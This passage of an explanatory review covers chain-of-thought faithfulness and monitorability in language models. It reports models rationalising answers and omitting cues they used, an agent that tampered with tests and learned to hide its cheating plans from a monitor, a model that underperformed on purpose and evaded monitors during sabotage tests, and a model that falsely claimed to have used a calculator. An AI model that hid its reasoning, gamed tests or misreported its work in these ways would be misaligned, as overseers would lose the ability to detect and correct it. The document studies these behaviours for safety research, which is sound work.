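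R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that his cues were more explicit, that the hosted copy of R1 may have changed, and that his judging was more generous. Young scored the same traces in two ways and got quite different results, so the judging clearly matters. In one method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace depended on the cue to reach its answer. In the other, a keyword search passed any trace with a suitable phrase, such as "the professor said", and a panel of three AI judges assessed only the rest.

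| Cue | Answers moved | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contain it | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone broke into the answer key and found it | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

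Nearly every trace in the second row referred to the professor, but Claude judged that only about half of them relied on the professor's opinion. A trace might mention the opinion, work through the question, and present the professor's answer as its own conclusion. Whether such a trace counts as faithful depends on whether it must acknowledge that the opinion affected the answer or only mention it. A single percentage doesn't show which standard was used, so scores from different studies are hard to compare.

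Under both methods, the models were more likely to acknowledge a stolen answer key than an answer they had supposedly given earlier. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this pattern holds more widely, traces may be better at revealing obvious rule-breaking than everyday influences like deference to the user.

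### Contradictions without a planted cue

A planted cue is artificial, and models might write differently when nobody is trying to bias them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for unfaithfulness in questions without planted cues. For example, models were asked whether Lota, Chile, has a larger area than Buffalo, New York, and separately whether Buffalo has a larger area than Lota. A model that answers yes to both contradicts itself, so at least one of its two arguments must be wrong.

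They wrote 7,400 such pairs, on topics such as the areas of places and the release dates of films, and had each model answer every question ten times. To exclude simple mistakes, they counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors followed a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type.

The rates in early 2025 were well below those from planted cues. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest rate, 19.6%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning at 16.3%. R1 scored 5.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate, 3.2%, with a small reasoning budget, but its rate was higher with a large budget. It often declined to answer for lack of information when the budget was small, but answered anyway and invented reasons when the budget was large. When asked to compare the release dates of two films,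 it answered yes 25 times out of 25 with the films in one order and 23 times out of 25 with the order reversed, changing the date it gave for the same film to fit each answer.

It looks as if the model settled on yes and then found a date to support it, but Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of a question may instead affect which facts the model recalls, and that those facts may then lead it to the answer. In that case the trace would be a faithful record of the reasoning, and only the recalled facts would be wrong. They think rationalisation is more likely because the bias is so systematic and because measurements inside the models could partly predict it before the reasoning began.

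They also found gaps in the reasoning of mathematical traces. In a school problem about bananas, GPT-4o wrote the impossible equation y = 2 × y, and a few steps later used y = 2 × 70 without noting any correction. The model must have got the second equation without relying on the first. On problems from the Putnam, a very hard university competition, models sometimes reached a correct answer through plainly illogical steps. A gap like this in a published trace may mean that the model did the missing work without writing it down, or that it guessed.

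### Current models

Outsiders can no longer run a clean hint test on most of the leading hosted models, because they see only a summary of the reasoning trace. Suppose a hint changes 40 answers, and the raw traces for 30 of them mention it. If the summariser drops ten of those mentions as minor details, the score falls from 75% to 50%, though the raw traces haven't changed. Only the developers have the raw traces, so the best evidence on these models would have to come from the system cards they publish with new models to report on them.

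Davies and Bearman compared these reports up to October 2026 and found that no leading developer publishes a full set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic reports scores for unfaithful thinking from an automated audit of its models' behaviour. The audit consistently finds some unfaithful thinking, though less in more powerful models. Google DeepMind doesn't systematically report faithfulness in its safety reports. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less faithful than an earlier model in some scenarios. The companies use different methods, so these results can't show whose traces are the most faithful.

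OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its trace, and better able to control what it writes there. In adversarial tests where OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage tasks. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra broke safety and security rules less often than its predecessor. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden codes.

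A model that can't control what its reasoning trace says can't easily use the trace to mislead. Better control therefore removes one reason to trust the trace, though it doesn't make the trace false. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic found a slight increase in this control in Claude Mythos 5.1, but Google DeepMind found that Gemini 4 Argon had no more of it than Gemini 3.1 Pro after adjusting for trace length.

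### From test results to distrust

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using reasoning traces treated them as a way to interpret the model. In medical AI the figure was 16 of 42. The test results suggest that many of these papers assume too much, and some readers go further and conclude that nobody can trust a published trace. That argument has four premises:

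- When researchers know what moved a model's answer, the trace often fails to mention it.
- The same thing happens in ordinary work, where nobody has planted a cue.
- A reader can't tell from the text which traces leave something out.
- A published trace is no more faithful than the raw trace behind it.

Tests give solid evidence that the written steps can omit a cue that influenced the answer, though the rates vary with the cue and the judge. Even by Young's R1 figure, the more favourable of the two, about one in four influenced answers came with no acknowledgement of the cue.

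Publication probably makes this problem worse, because a person or model that shortens a trace has no extra access to the network's computation. A final answer usually tells a reader even less, and can reveal far less than a trace that omits some influences. Using a rough keyword search, Young found that about 87.5% of traces mentioned the cue, compared with 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* describes an Anthropic test in which Claude Mythos Preview continued attempts to compromise research more often than Claude Opus 4.6 did. When it continued, its outputs were also much more likely to depart from its own reasoning.

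The argument is weaker when people extend it from planted cues to ordinary work, and when they conclude that a trace can't be trusted because it omits something.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete accounts as unfaithful. A network computes many things in parallel, and any readable account has to leave most of them out. Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models whose traces failed to mention the hint at least 80% of the time. Many of these traces still contained reasoning that the answer depended on, according to other faithfulness tests, which check whether the answer changes when researchers remove the trace or make the model unlearn one of its steps.

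They also sampled 16 traces per question and measured how often at least one mentioned the cue. For the professor cue, this rate reached nearly 90% in one model but stayed below 50% in the other two. More samples made little difference with the other cues. They take the rise as evidence that the traces were only incomplete, which seems too generous. A model that mentions the cue in 13% of its traces has about an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent tries, but someone reading a single published trace has an 87% chance of seeing no mention of it.

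### METR's reply

METR's broader objection is that a model can use a cue like "the professor thinks it's B" in a single pass, without writing anything about the professor. A test with such an easy cue therefore reveals little about work that the model can do only in writing, where METR expects traces to be most informative.

To test this, METR wrote 131 cues of varying difficulty. Some gave the answer directly, while others hid it in a calculation, such as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002, or in an email exchange about a brainteaser. For each cue, METR measured how often the model could work out the answer without writing any reasoning. It then attached the cues to mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten earlier attempts. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple choice, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the cue.

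METR scored the traces by two standards. Under strict faithfulness, the trace has to acknowledge the cue. Under relaxed faithfulness, it only has to show every major step of working the cue out. In METR's example, the cue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the trace describes a dream about multiplying 8 by 2, later adds 7 to the result, and ends with 23. This trace fails the strict standard because it attributes the multiplication to an invented dream instead of acknowledging the cue, but it passes the relaxed one because it shows both steps of the arithmetic.

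Even with hard cues, the models were unreliable by the strict standard but almost perfect by the relaxed one. In 21,272 runs with cues that the models couldn't use without written reasoning, METR found only three traces that plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the cue.

METR also tested whether a monitor could tell from the trace that a model had used a cue. An AI detector that saw the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the cue, caught 99.3% of the runs that used one. It caught about 99% even when the cue was so easy that the model never needed to write about it. This makes sense because a trace in which the model struggles with a hard problem and then suddenly produces the right number looks suspicious, whether or not it mentions where the number came from. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, argues more generally that a monitor needs only enough information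 to predict the behavior it is watching for, such as whether the model will cause harm, and for most purposes doesn't need a faithful trace.

These results have serious limitations, most of which METR points out. The models often ignored the cues, so METR used an unnatural prompt that pushed them to use the cues and may also have made them mention the cues more. The detector wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest runs. If 1,000 runs out of a million involved misconduct, it would catch about 993 of them and raise nearly 38,000 false alarms. Professional prompt writers spent 119 hours trying to make 2025 models hide their use of cues and never evaded the detector, but Astra has since evaded OpenAI's monitors in some tests.

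*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) disputes METR's conclusion in its title and distinguishes influence (why a model gave an answer) from process (what steps it took). METR's relaxed standard mostly covers process. In the dream example, a reader would learn how the model got from 7, 8 and 2 to 23, but would be wrong about where the three numbers came from. This may not matter to a safety monitor, since the strange story is itself a warning, but it matters to a mathematician who wants to know where the key idea in a proof came from. A long calculation that the model couldn't have done without writing out the steps will probably show up in the raw trace. But if the model remembered the idea from a paper in its training data, recalling it may have taken a single pass, and the model may present it in the trace as something that just seemed worth trying.

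Extended working that leads to the answer is fairly good evidence that the model did that work, but if the steps don't mention a hint, a source or a preference, that is weak evidence that none was involved.

### Training that changes what a trace contains

Training can also teach a model what to leave out of its trace. Chen and colleagues found a mild version of this when they used reinforcement learning that rewarded only answers. As the models learned to exploit cues for reward, the cues appeared in their traces less than 2% of the time, according to Young. The training neither penalised nor rewarded mentioning them.

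In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied what happens when developers penalise the content of a trace. They gave an AI agent partly finished programs and told it to make all the tests pass. The agent sometimes cheated by tampering with the tests, and during training it found two tricks that worked in nearly every task. OpenAI reports that a second model, which read the traces and actions, was very successful at catching the cheating because the agent often wrote down its plan.

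The agent was then trained with a lower reward whenever the monitor caught it planning to cheat. A little of this training made the agent more capable and reduced its cheating, but with too much, it learned to keep the plan out of its trace and still cheated at a significant rate.

The scoring rule described earlier for R1-Zero shows how this can happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes 16 attempts at a task. In ten it cheats and writes about it, in four it cheats without writing about it, and in two it does the work honestly. All 16 pass the tests, but the monitor cuts the reward of the first ten from 1 to 0. The mean reward is 0.375, and the silent cheats and the honest attempts get the same advantage, about +1.29. Training makes both more likely, and there are twice as many silent cheats. The monitor flags steadily fewer attempts whether the model learns to cheat silently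 or to work honestly, because it detects only the cheating that the model writes about.

This is why the accidental grading of traces at OpenAI and Anthropic caused concern. Redwood Research, which reviewed OpenAI's investigation before publication, reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI also had reassuring evidence. Graders that could see the traces gave much the same rewards as graders that couldn't, and the models' scores on a general test of monitorability stayed about the same during the affected training.

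Redwood found this fairly convincing, and said it removed about 80% of the extra concern. The remaining worry is about rare statements. Suppose the model wrote about wanting power in one of every 1,000 affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those. That would be 15 attempts in a million, too few to show up in either of OpenAI's checks. But training runs are so large that this might still teach the model not to write such things. Redwood put the chance of this at around 3%. If it did happen, OpenAI would have lost evidence of the kind of problem it reads traces to find.

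Anthropic's lapses were more frequent. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two incidents besides the error that exposed 8% of episodes. In one, less than 0.01% of Claude Opus 4.6's traces were exposed near the end of its training. In the other, Claude Opus 4's traces were exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this. Redwood estimates that a couple of weeks of one person's work would have produced a process that caught most such errors. Exposure means that the scoring system had access to the traces, not necessarily that it penalised anything in them.

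Other parts of training may influence traces more than accidents of this kind do. The same network produces the trace and the answer, so training that makes answers more polite and confident can do the same to traces. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists this as a possible cause of less informative traces, along with rewards that fail to capture what the developer wanted. Redwood suspects that spillover from answers has affected Anthropic's traces more than the accidents did, because Anthropic's models don't sharply separate thinking from answering. Models can also pick up habits when developers train them on earlier models' outputs.

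A developer could therefore hide every trace from its graders and still end up with traces that look cleaner than the behaviour behind them. A reader of a calm, orderly trace can't tell whether the model had no doubts or had learned not to write them down. A record of what the graders could see during training would help, as would traces from earlier in the same training run, which might show whether the model once wrote down doubts or plans to cheat.

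## Reasoning that need not be written down

Researchers use hint tests to look for influences on an answer that the trace doesn't mention. To test whether the answer depends on the trace at all, they edit the trace and see whether the answer changes.

### Changing the trace

Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic introduced several of the standard tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Each takes a trace that the model has already written, alters it, and has the model answer from the altered version. Later researchers added the resampling of single sentences. Applied to the problem about James's sprints, the tests would look like this:

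| Test | Change to the trace | If the answer changes | If the answer is still 540 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting | Stop after "3 × 3 = 9 sprints" and demand an answer | The model needed to write more | It could do the rest without writing, or had the answer from the start |
| Inserting an error | Write "3 × 3 = 6 sprints" and let the model continue | The model used the line | It ignored the line, or noticed the error and repaired it |
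| Filler | Replace the whole trace with dots | The model needed the words | The problem was easy enough to solve without them |
| Resampling | Remove one sentence and let the model continue from there, many times | The sentence affected the outcome | The model gets to the same place by another route |

Lanham and colleagues compared a model's answers with and without a trace on questions from eight multiple-choice tests. The answer with a trace differed from the immediate answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of mostly school-level science questions. Replacing the trace with dots gave no improvement over answering immediately. On most of the tests, larger models depended less on their traces than smaller ones, presumably because the same questions were easier for them.

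A changed answer is usually better evidence than an unchanged one, though it isn't perfect. A trace that stops in the middle of a calculation is unlike most of the model's training text, and the model may answer badly partly for that reason.

Tests that insert errors into a trace are the easiest of these tests to misread. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the traces of open-weight reasoning models at fixed points, on problems in mathematics, science and logic. They made seven kinds of change, ranging from rewording to false steps. The models usually recovered, though less often when the change came early, and larger models recovered more reliably. The traces often contained expressions of doubt before the recovery, and irrelevant or false text could make a trace more than three times as long. Rewording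 removed expressions of doubt, shortened the traces and lowered accuracy.

The models got the right answer whatever these traces contained, but the final scores alone can't show whether they used the traces. To find out, a researcher has to read what the model wrote after an error. Suppose a model reads "6 sprints", writes "Wait, three times three is nine", and works forward from nine. It has rejected the false line and replaced it, and the extra length suggests that it needed the replacement. If it goes straight from six sprints to 540 metres without comment, the false line probably had very little effect on the answer. GPT-4o's impossible equation about bananas looked like this second case.

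### Sentences that decide the outcome

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how much individual sentences affected a model's final answer. They had the model continue 100 times from just before a sentence, then compared the final answers that followed the original sentence with those that followed a replacement with a different meaning. If, say, 80% of the answers were right after the original and 30% after a replacement, the sentence had a large effect.

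One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which makes 20. It then suggested converting the number to decimal, got 419,430, and found that this needs only 19 binary digits. The first count was one too high because 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. The suggestion to convert strongly affected whether the model ended with the right answer.

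Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered one generally mattered more than sentences that carried out a calculation. The calculations may still have been necessary, because a model that skips one can do it a few lines later, so removing the first attempt changes little. The test finds the places where a solution could have gone another way, and much of the work may happen elsewhere. The researchers also chose problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, where a single sentence is most likely to make a difference.

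This is a problem for anyone who reads an abridged trace. An editor shortening the binary problem would naturally keep the arithmetic and cut a line beginning "Alternatively, maybe I can". The reader would then see a correct conversion to decimal and would not know that the model nearly answered 20.

### Text that helps without meaning anything

Lanham and colleagues' model gained nothing from dots, but a model can learn to use them. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small transformer on puzzles such as checking whether any three items in a list add up to zero. When it could write a row of dots first, it solved puzzles that it couldn't solve when it had to answer immediately.

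The dots contain no information, but each one lets the network run another set of calculations, which it can use to check different triples in parallel. Dots don't help with a long chain of steps in the same way, because a dot can't carry the result of one pass to the next. It was also hard to teach the network to use the dots, and it learned only from training examples that showed how to divide the puzzle into parallel parts.

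Commercial models of that time did not benefit from filler on ordinary tests, but some later ones do. In December 2025, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 45% of a set of mathematics problems without written reasoning. Its score rose to about 51% when the prompt repeated each problem several times, and filler also improved it.

Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, went further and trained models on traces that were wrong for the problem. The models had to find a path through a maze, and the training traces recorded the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, so a program could check whether each step was valid. Models trained on correct traces often found the right path after writing an invalid trace. The researchers then trained a new model with each maze paired with the trace from a different maze. It did about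 as well as the models trained on correct traces, and in some cases better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

So a trace can help a model get the right answer even if its steps don't mean what they appear to mean. But we can't assume the same of every English trace from a leading model. The maze models learned an artificial notation from scratch, and nothing in their training tied it to any other meaning. A leading model learned from an enormous amount of human writing in which "so the total is nine" means that the total is nine, and the reasoning models that von Recum and colleagues tested reacted to the meaning of the inserted text.

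### How much a model can do without writing

Korbak and colleagues argued that hard enough tasks force some of the reasoning into text. Suppose a task takes D steps that have to happen in order, and the network can do d of them in one pass. Then:

passes needed ≥ D / d

If D is 1,000 and d is 50, the model needs at least 20 passes and has to carry intermediate results between them in the text. If d rises to 100, ten passes are enough. These numbers are invented, and nobody can count the steps in a real problem this exactly, but they illustrate that the argument guarantees only a minimum of useful text, which could be a few dozen tokens in a trace of 20,000. D may also be smaller than it looks if the model has learned a shortcut or memorized a similar problem.

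Researchers can measure the limit more directly by making a model answer problems without any written working. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, did this with mathematics problems and rated their difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take the student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed problems that would take about six.

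Both times are estimates, and competition problems are short and self-contained. A research proof that takes an expert weeks is far harder than a 40-minute problem, so a model would presumably still have to write a lot down. But it can now do much more reasoning between written steps. In 2025, METR found almost no hidden reasoning when its cues were too hard for the models to use without writing, but many tasks that were too hard to do without writing then may not be now.

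Better pre-training is one cause of the change, according to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). The study finds that models with lower perplexity after pre-training are better at unwritten reasoning. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gives each of those tokens a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives them 1/5 has a perplexity of 5.

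Human writers skip steps. If a textbook says that 17 times 24 is 408 without showing the multiplication, a model can predict "408" confidently only if it has memorized the product or computes it before writing it. A model that gets better at predicting such text also gets better at unwritten arithmetic. Developers can't easily avoid this, since the whole aim of ordinary pre-training is to lower perplexity.

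draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between the two. Newer models usually differ from older ones in size and later training as well, so a correlation across models can't show by itself how much perplexity contributes.

### What OpenAI changed in Astra

Architecture can add to the effect. In early September 2026, The Information, a technology publication, reported that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which, as described earlier, means running some of its layers repeatedly. The intermediate results of those passes never become text. Kahn explains that researchers call them "neuralese" because the network can use them but people can't read them.

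Looped transformers are commercially attractive because they let a smaller network do more. Kahn cites studies in which they matched ordinary transformers with 50 to 90% less computing power. Shorter traces would also give distillers less to copy.

*What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying that, if true, the report "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the looping so that the model's reasoning stayed legible. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, didn't deny that Astra uses the technique. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that he also co-wrote Korbak and colleagues' paper,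 which asked developers to evaluate and report how well others can monitor their models.

Pachocki's main evidence was the depth figure given earlier, which is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim takes this to mean that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning. That is partly right, because a model that did everything in loops could answer with no trace, and Astra still writes traces. But depth limits how many steps the network can do in sequence, and is a poor guide to how much each step achieves. If pre-training has taught the network better methods, it can solve much harder problems with twice the depth, or with no extra depth. The 40-minute result is therefore compatible with Pachocki's figure, and is more informative about what a trace might omit.

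Pachocki also expected monitoring to get harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. OpenAI's November study supports him on pre-training, but it also finds that some architectural changes increase unwritten reasoning. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of Astra's improvement came from pre-training and how much from architectural changes. Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with proper technical specifications.

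A short trace has become weaker evidence that a problem took little thought. Suppose a trace states a useful lemma (a small result on the way to a larger one) without showing how the model found it. If the trace came from an early reasoning model, a reader could reasonably suspect that the model had remembered or guessed the lemma. Astra might instead have worked it out in full between one line and the next, and the text would look the same in all three cases.

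### Whether a model can control its trace

A model that must write its reasoning down might still be able to choose what the text says. Researchers call this controllability, and they usually test it with harmless instructions. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, combines existing test problems with instructions such as writing the trace only in lowercase or avoiding certain relevant words, for a total of more than 13,000 tasks. The score is the share of traces that follow the instruction.

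Of the 13 reasoning models tested, the leading ones scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. The models often wrote in their traces that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring the trace raised scores slightly. Larger models scored somewhat higher, but scores fell with longer reasoning and with more reinforcement learning. One small open model, a version of OLMo 3 trained on mathematics, lost more than 90% of its score during that training.

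Length alone could explain part of this. Suppose a model has a 99.9% chance of following the lowercase rule at each token. It has about a 90% chance of getting through 100 tokens without a slip, but less than a 1% chance of getting through 5,000. A low score on long traces therefore doesn't show that the model can't control a particular sentence.

In November, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning can raise controllability, as can training on text that other models generated. This is compatible with the earlier OLMo finding, because "reinforcement learning" covers different kinds of training. The OLMo model was trained on mathematics, where following an instruction about the style of the trace earns no reward and a longer trace gives more chances to break the instruction. Leading models are trained on many kinds of task, some of which reward close attention to instructions, and a model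 could carry that habit into its trace. Training on text from earlier models could have the same effect if those models had already learned to reason in a particular style.

That explanation is likely but not established. In March, OpenAI said it didn't understand why controllability was low. METR (2026) provides some support for the explanation. It fine-tuned open models on examples of reasoning that followed instructions and found that they also got better at following instructions on OpenAI's test. The behaviour a model practises seems to matter more than whether the training method is reinforcement learning.

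According to 凤凰网, AISI also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their traces when told to. They still had trouble keeping this up when the trace ran to tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show whether models would do this unprompted, and AISI gives no figures for how often anything similar happens in ordinary use.

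The trend also differs between companies. Cheng (2026) notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its traces than any later model, but nobody knew this when it was released because OpenAI's test didn't exist yet. Google's finding that Gemini 4 Argon had no more control than Gemini 3.1 Pro is therefore less reassuring.

### Monitorability over the past year

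Unwritten reasoning and controllability are only indirect measures of monitorability, which is what safety researchers want to know about. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A model could be capable of a lot of unwritten reasoning and still write down everything an observer needs.

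*Monitoring Monitorability* measures it more directly, by giving a monitor a set of runs, some with the behaviour of interest and some without. Its score multiplies two rates:

score = share of real cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor that flags everything catches every real case but clears none of the others, so it scores 0. One that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that catches 90% of real cases and clears 80% of the others scores 0.72.

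The results at the end of 2025 were fairly encouraging. Most leading models could be monitored fairly well, though not perfectly, and longer traces generally made monitoring easier. Reinforcement learning at the scale used then did not make models significantly harder to monitor. A developer could also sometimes replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, which would be about as capable and easier to monitor but would cost more to run.

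A year later, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded in AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In its account of Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI accepts that the model is less monitorable and says it takes this very seriously. It also says that for a large public release, it relies mainly on the model being well behaved and treats monitoring as an extra layer of protection.

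Some of the damage is avoidable. Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng quotes, describes a small training run, not part of any product, that put pressure on the content of traces. During the run, the share of the model's reward hacks (tricks that earn the reward without doing the task properly) that went unmentioned in the trace rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run that removed access to the traces, that share stayed about the same. The result matches what Baker and colleagues found at OpenAI, and the comparison run adds evidence that the pressure on the traces caused the increase.

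Training might also be able to make traces more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its trace carries information about its own output. They measure this as mutual information, which is the amount of uncertainty about the output that the trace removes:

I(trace; output) = H(output) − H(output given trace)

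H is uncertainty in bits. If four answers are equally likely before someone reads the trace, H is 2 bits. If the trace narrows these to two equally likely answers, H falls to 1 bit, so the trace has supplied 1 bit. The method doesn't need a monitor to grade the traces, so it avoids directly teaching the model to evade one.

The method improved monitorability in all three tested models whose traces earlier training had deliberately made less monitorable. In models without such damage, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses and made the trace more relevant to the final answer. The second result is important because mutual information alone isn't enough. A trace that consists of "the answer is B" removes all uncertainty about the answer without showing how the model reached it. It isn't clear how well the method would work on a model that can do as much without writing as Astra can.

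Developers could at least publish how much reasoning their models can do without writing it down. In January, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommended that developers create and publish standard tests of monitorability. draganover wants every leading developer to report how hard a problem its models can solve without written reasoning, alongside the models' perplexity. Readers of a published trace could then roughly estimate how much unwritten reasoning could have happened between two lines.

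## What happens inside the model while it writes

Researchers who have a model's weights can record its activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token, and compare them with what the model writes. They can also change the activations partway through a forward pass and see whether the output changes.

### Features, graphs and interventions

An activation is a list of numbers. Few of these numbers mean anything alone, because the network spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations that respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 6.

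In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on how features influence one another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model of the time. It has four steps:

1. Train a replacement model, which imitates part of each layer using features that people can label. Haiku's had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.
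2. Run a prompt through it and label the active features by looking at other texts that activate them.
3. Draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how much each feature raised or lowered the others on the way to one output token.
4. Intervene in the original model by turning some features up or down, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The arithmetic behind the graph is simple. Each feature's input is a sum over the earlier features that feed it:

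input to B = sum of (activity of A × strength of the connection from A to B)

The fourth step is essential because the graph describes the replacement model, which might produce the same output as the original model in a different way. When Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin, with a weaker direct path from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered Sacramento. The model had used Texas as an intermediate step, although Texas appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

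### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku correctly answered 95 when asked for the sum in one word. When asked how it got that answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

The attribution graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. The other found the last digit exactly, using a feature that works like an entry in a memorized addition table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

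Ameisen and colleagues tested this by reversing the feature for the final 6. The last-digit path collapsed, the estimate of the size hardly changed, and the model confidently answered 98, which is what it would get by keeping the tens digit and adding 9 to 9. But when they reversed the feature for the final 9, the model answered 91, not the 92 that the same logic predicts. The features clearly affect the answer, but the simple account of what they do isn't exact.

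The table entry for 6 and 9 also turned up in places that don't look like addition. In one academic citation, the model had to predict the year of a journal's volume 36. The journal's first volume came out around 1960, so the year was 1995. Replacing the entry with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

Haiku's explanation was therefore partly right. The model did combine the 6 and the 9, but the graph contains no carrying and no separate addition of the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a different process. This case shows why asking a model how it found a result is a poor way to find out. It doesn't show that a trace written before an answer would be wrong, because Haiku wrote its explanation after answering.

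### Working backwards to a cosine

In the second case, the written steps came before the answer. Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it can't calculate that cosine directly. The user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4.

The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4, the answer the user had suggested. In the graph, the model got the 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by the 5 it was about to multiply by, so that the calculation would lead to the suggested answer. The written steps still read like an ordinary calculation. The true cosine is about 0.755.

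Lindsey and colleagues turned down each group of features in this path, and turning down those for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When they changed the number the user suggested, the written steps consistently arrived at the new number.

For comparison, the researchers gave the model a problem it could solve, the square root of 0.64. The graph showed it taking the square root of 64, and it gave the right answer whatever the user suggested. In a third version, the model had to find the cosine without a suggestion. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, though they couldn't rule out that their method had missed one.

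A hint test could have shown that the suggestion changed the answer and that the trace omitted this. The graph also shows that the suggestion entered the calculation at the cosine, the one step a reader can't easily check. It doesn't explain why the model relied on the suggestion. The researchers also chose the problem with a good idea of what they would find, so their task was easier than searching an ordinary trace for an unknown fault.

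### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

The replacement model is a rough copy, with a reconstruction error of 21.7% for Haiku. The researchers add the missing amount back as "error nodes", which make the output match the original model's but have no interpretation. On a request for malicious software written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how the model recognised the request as harmful.

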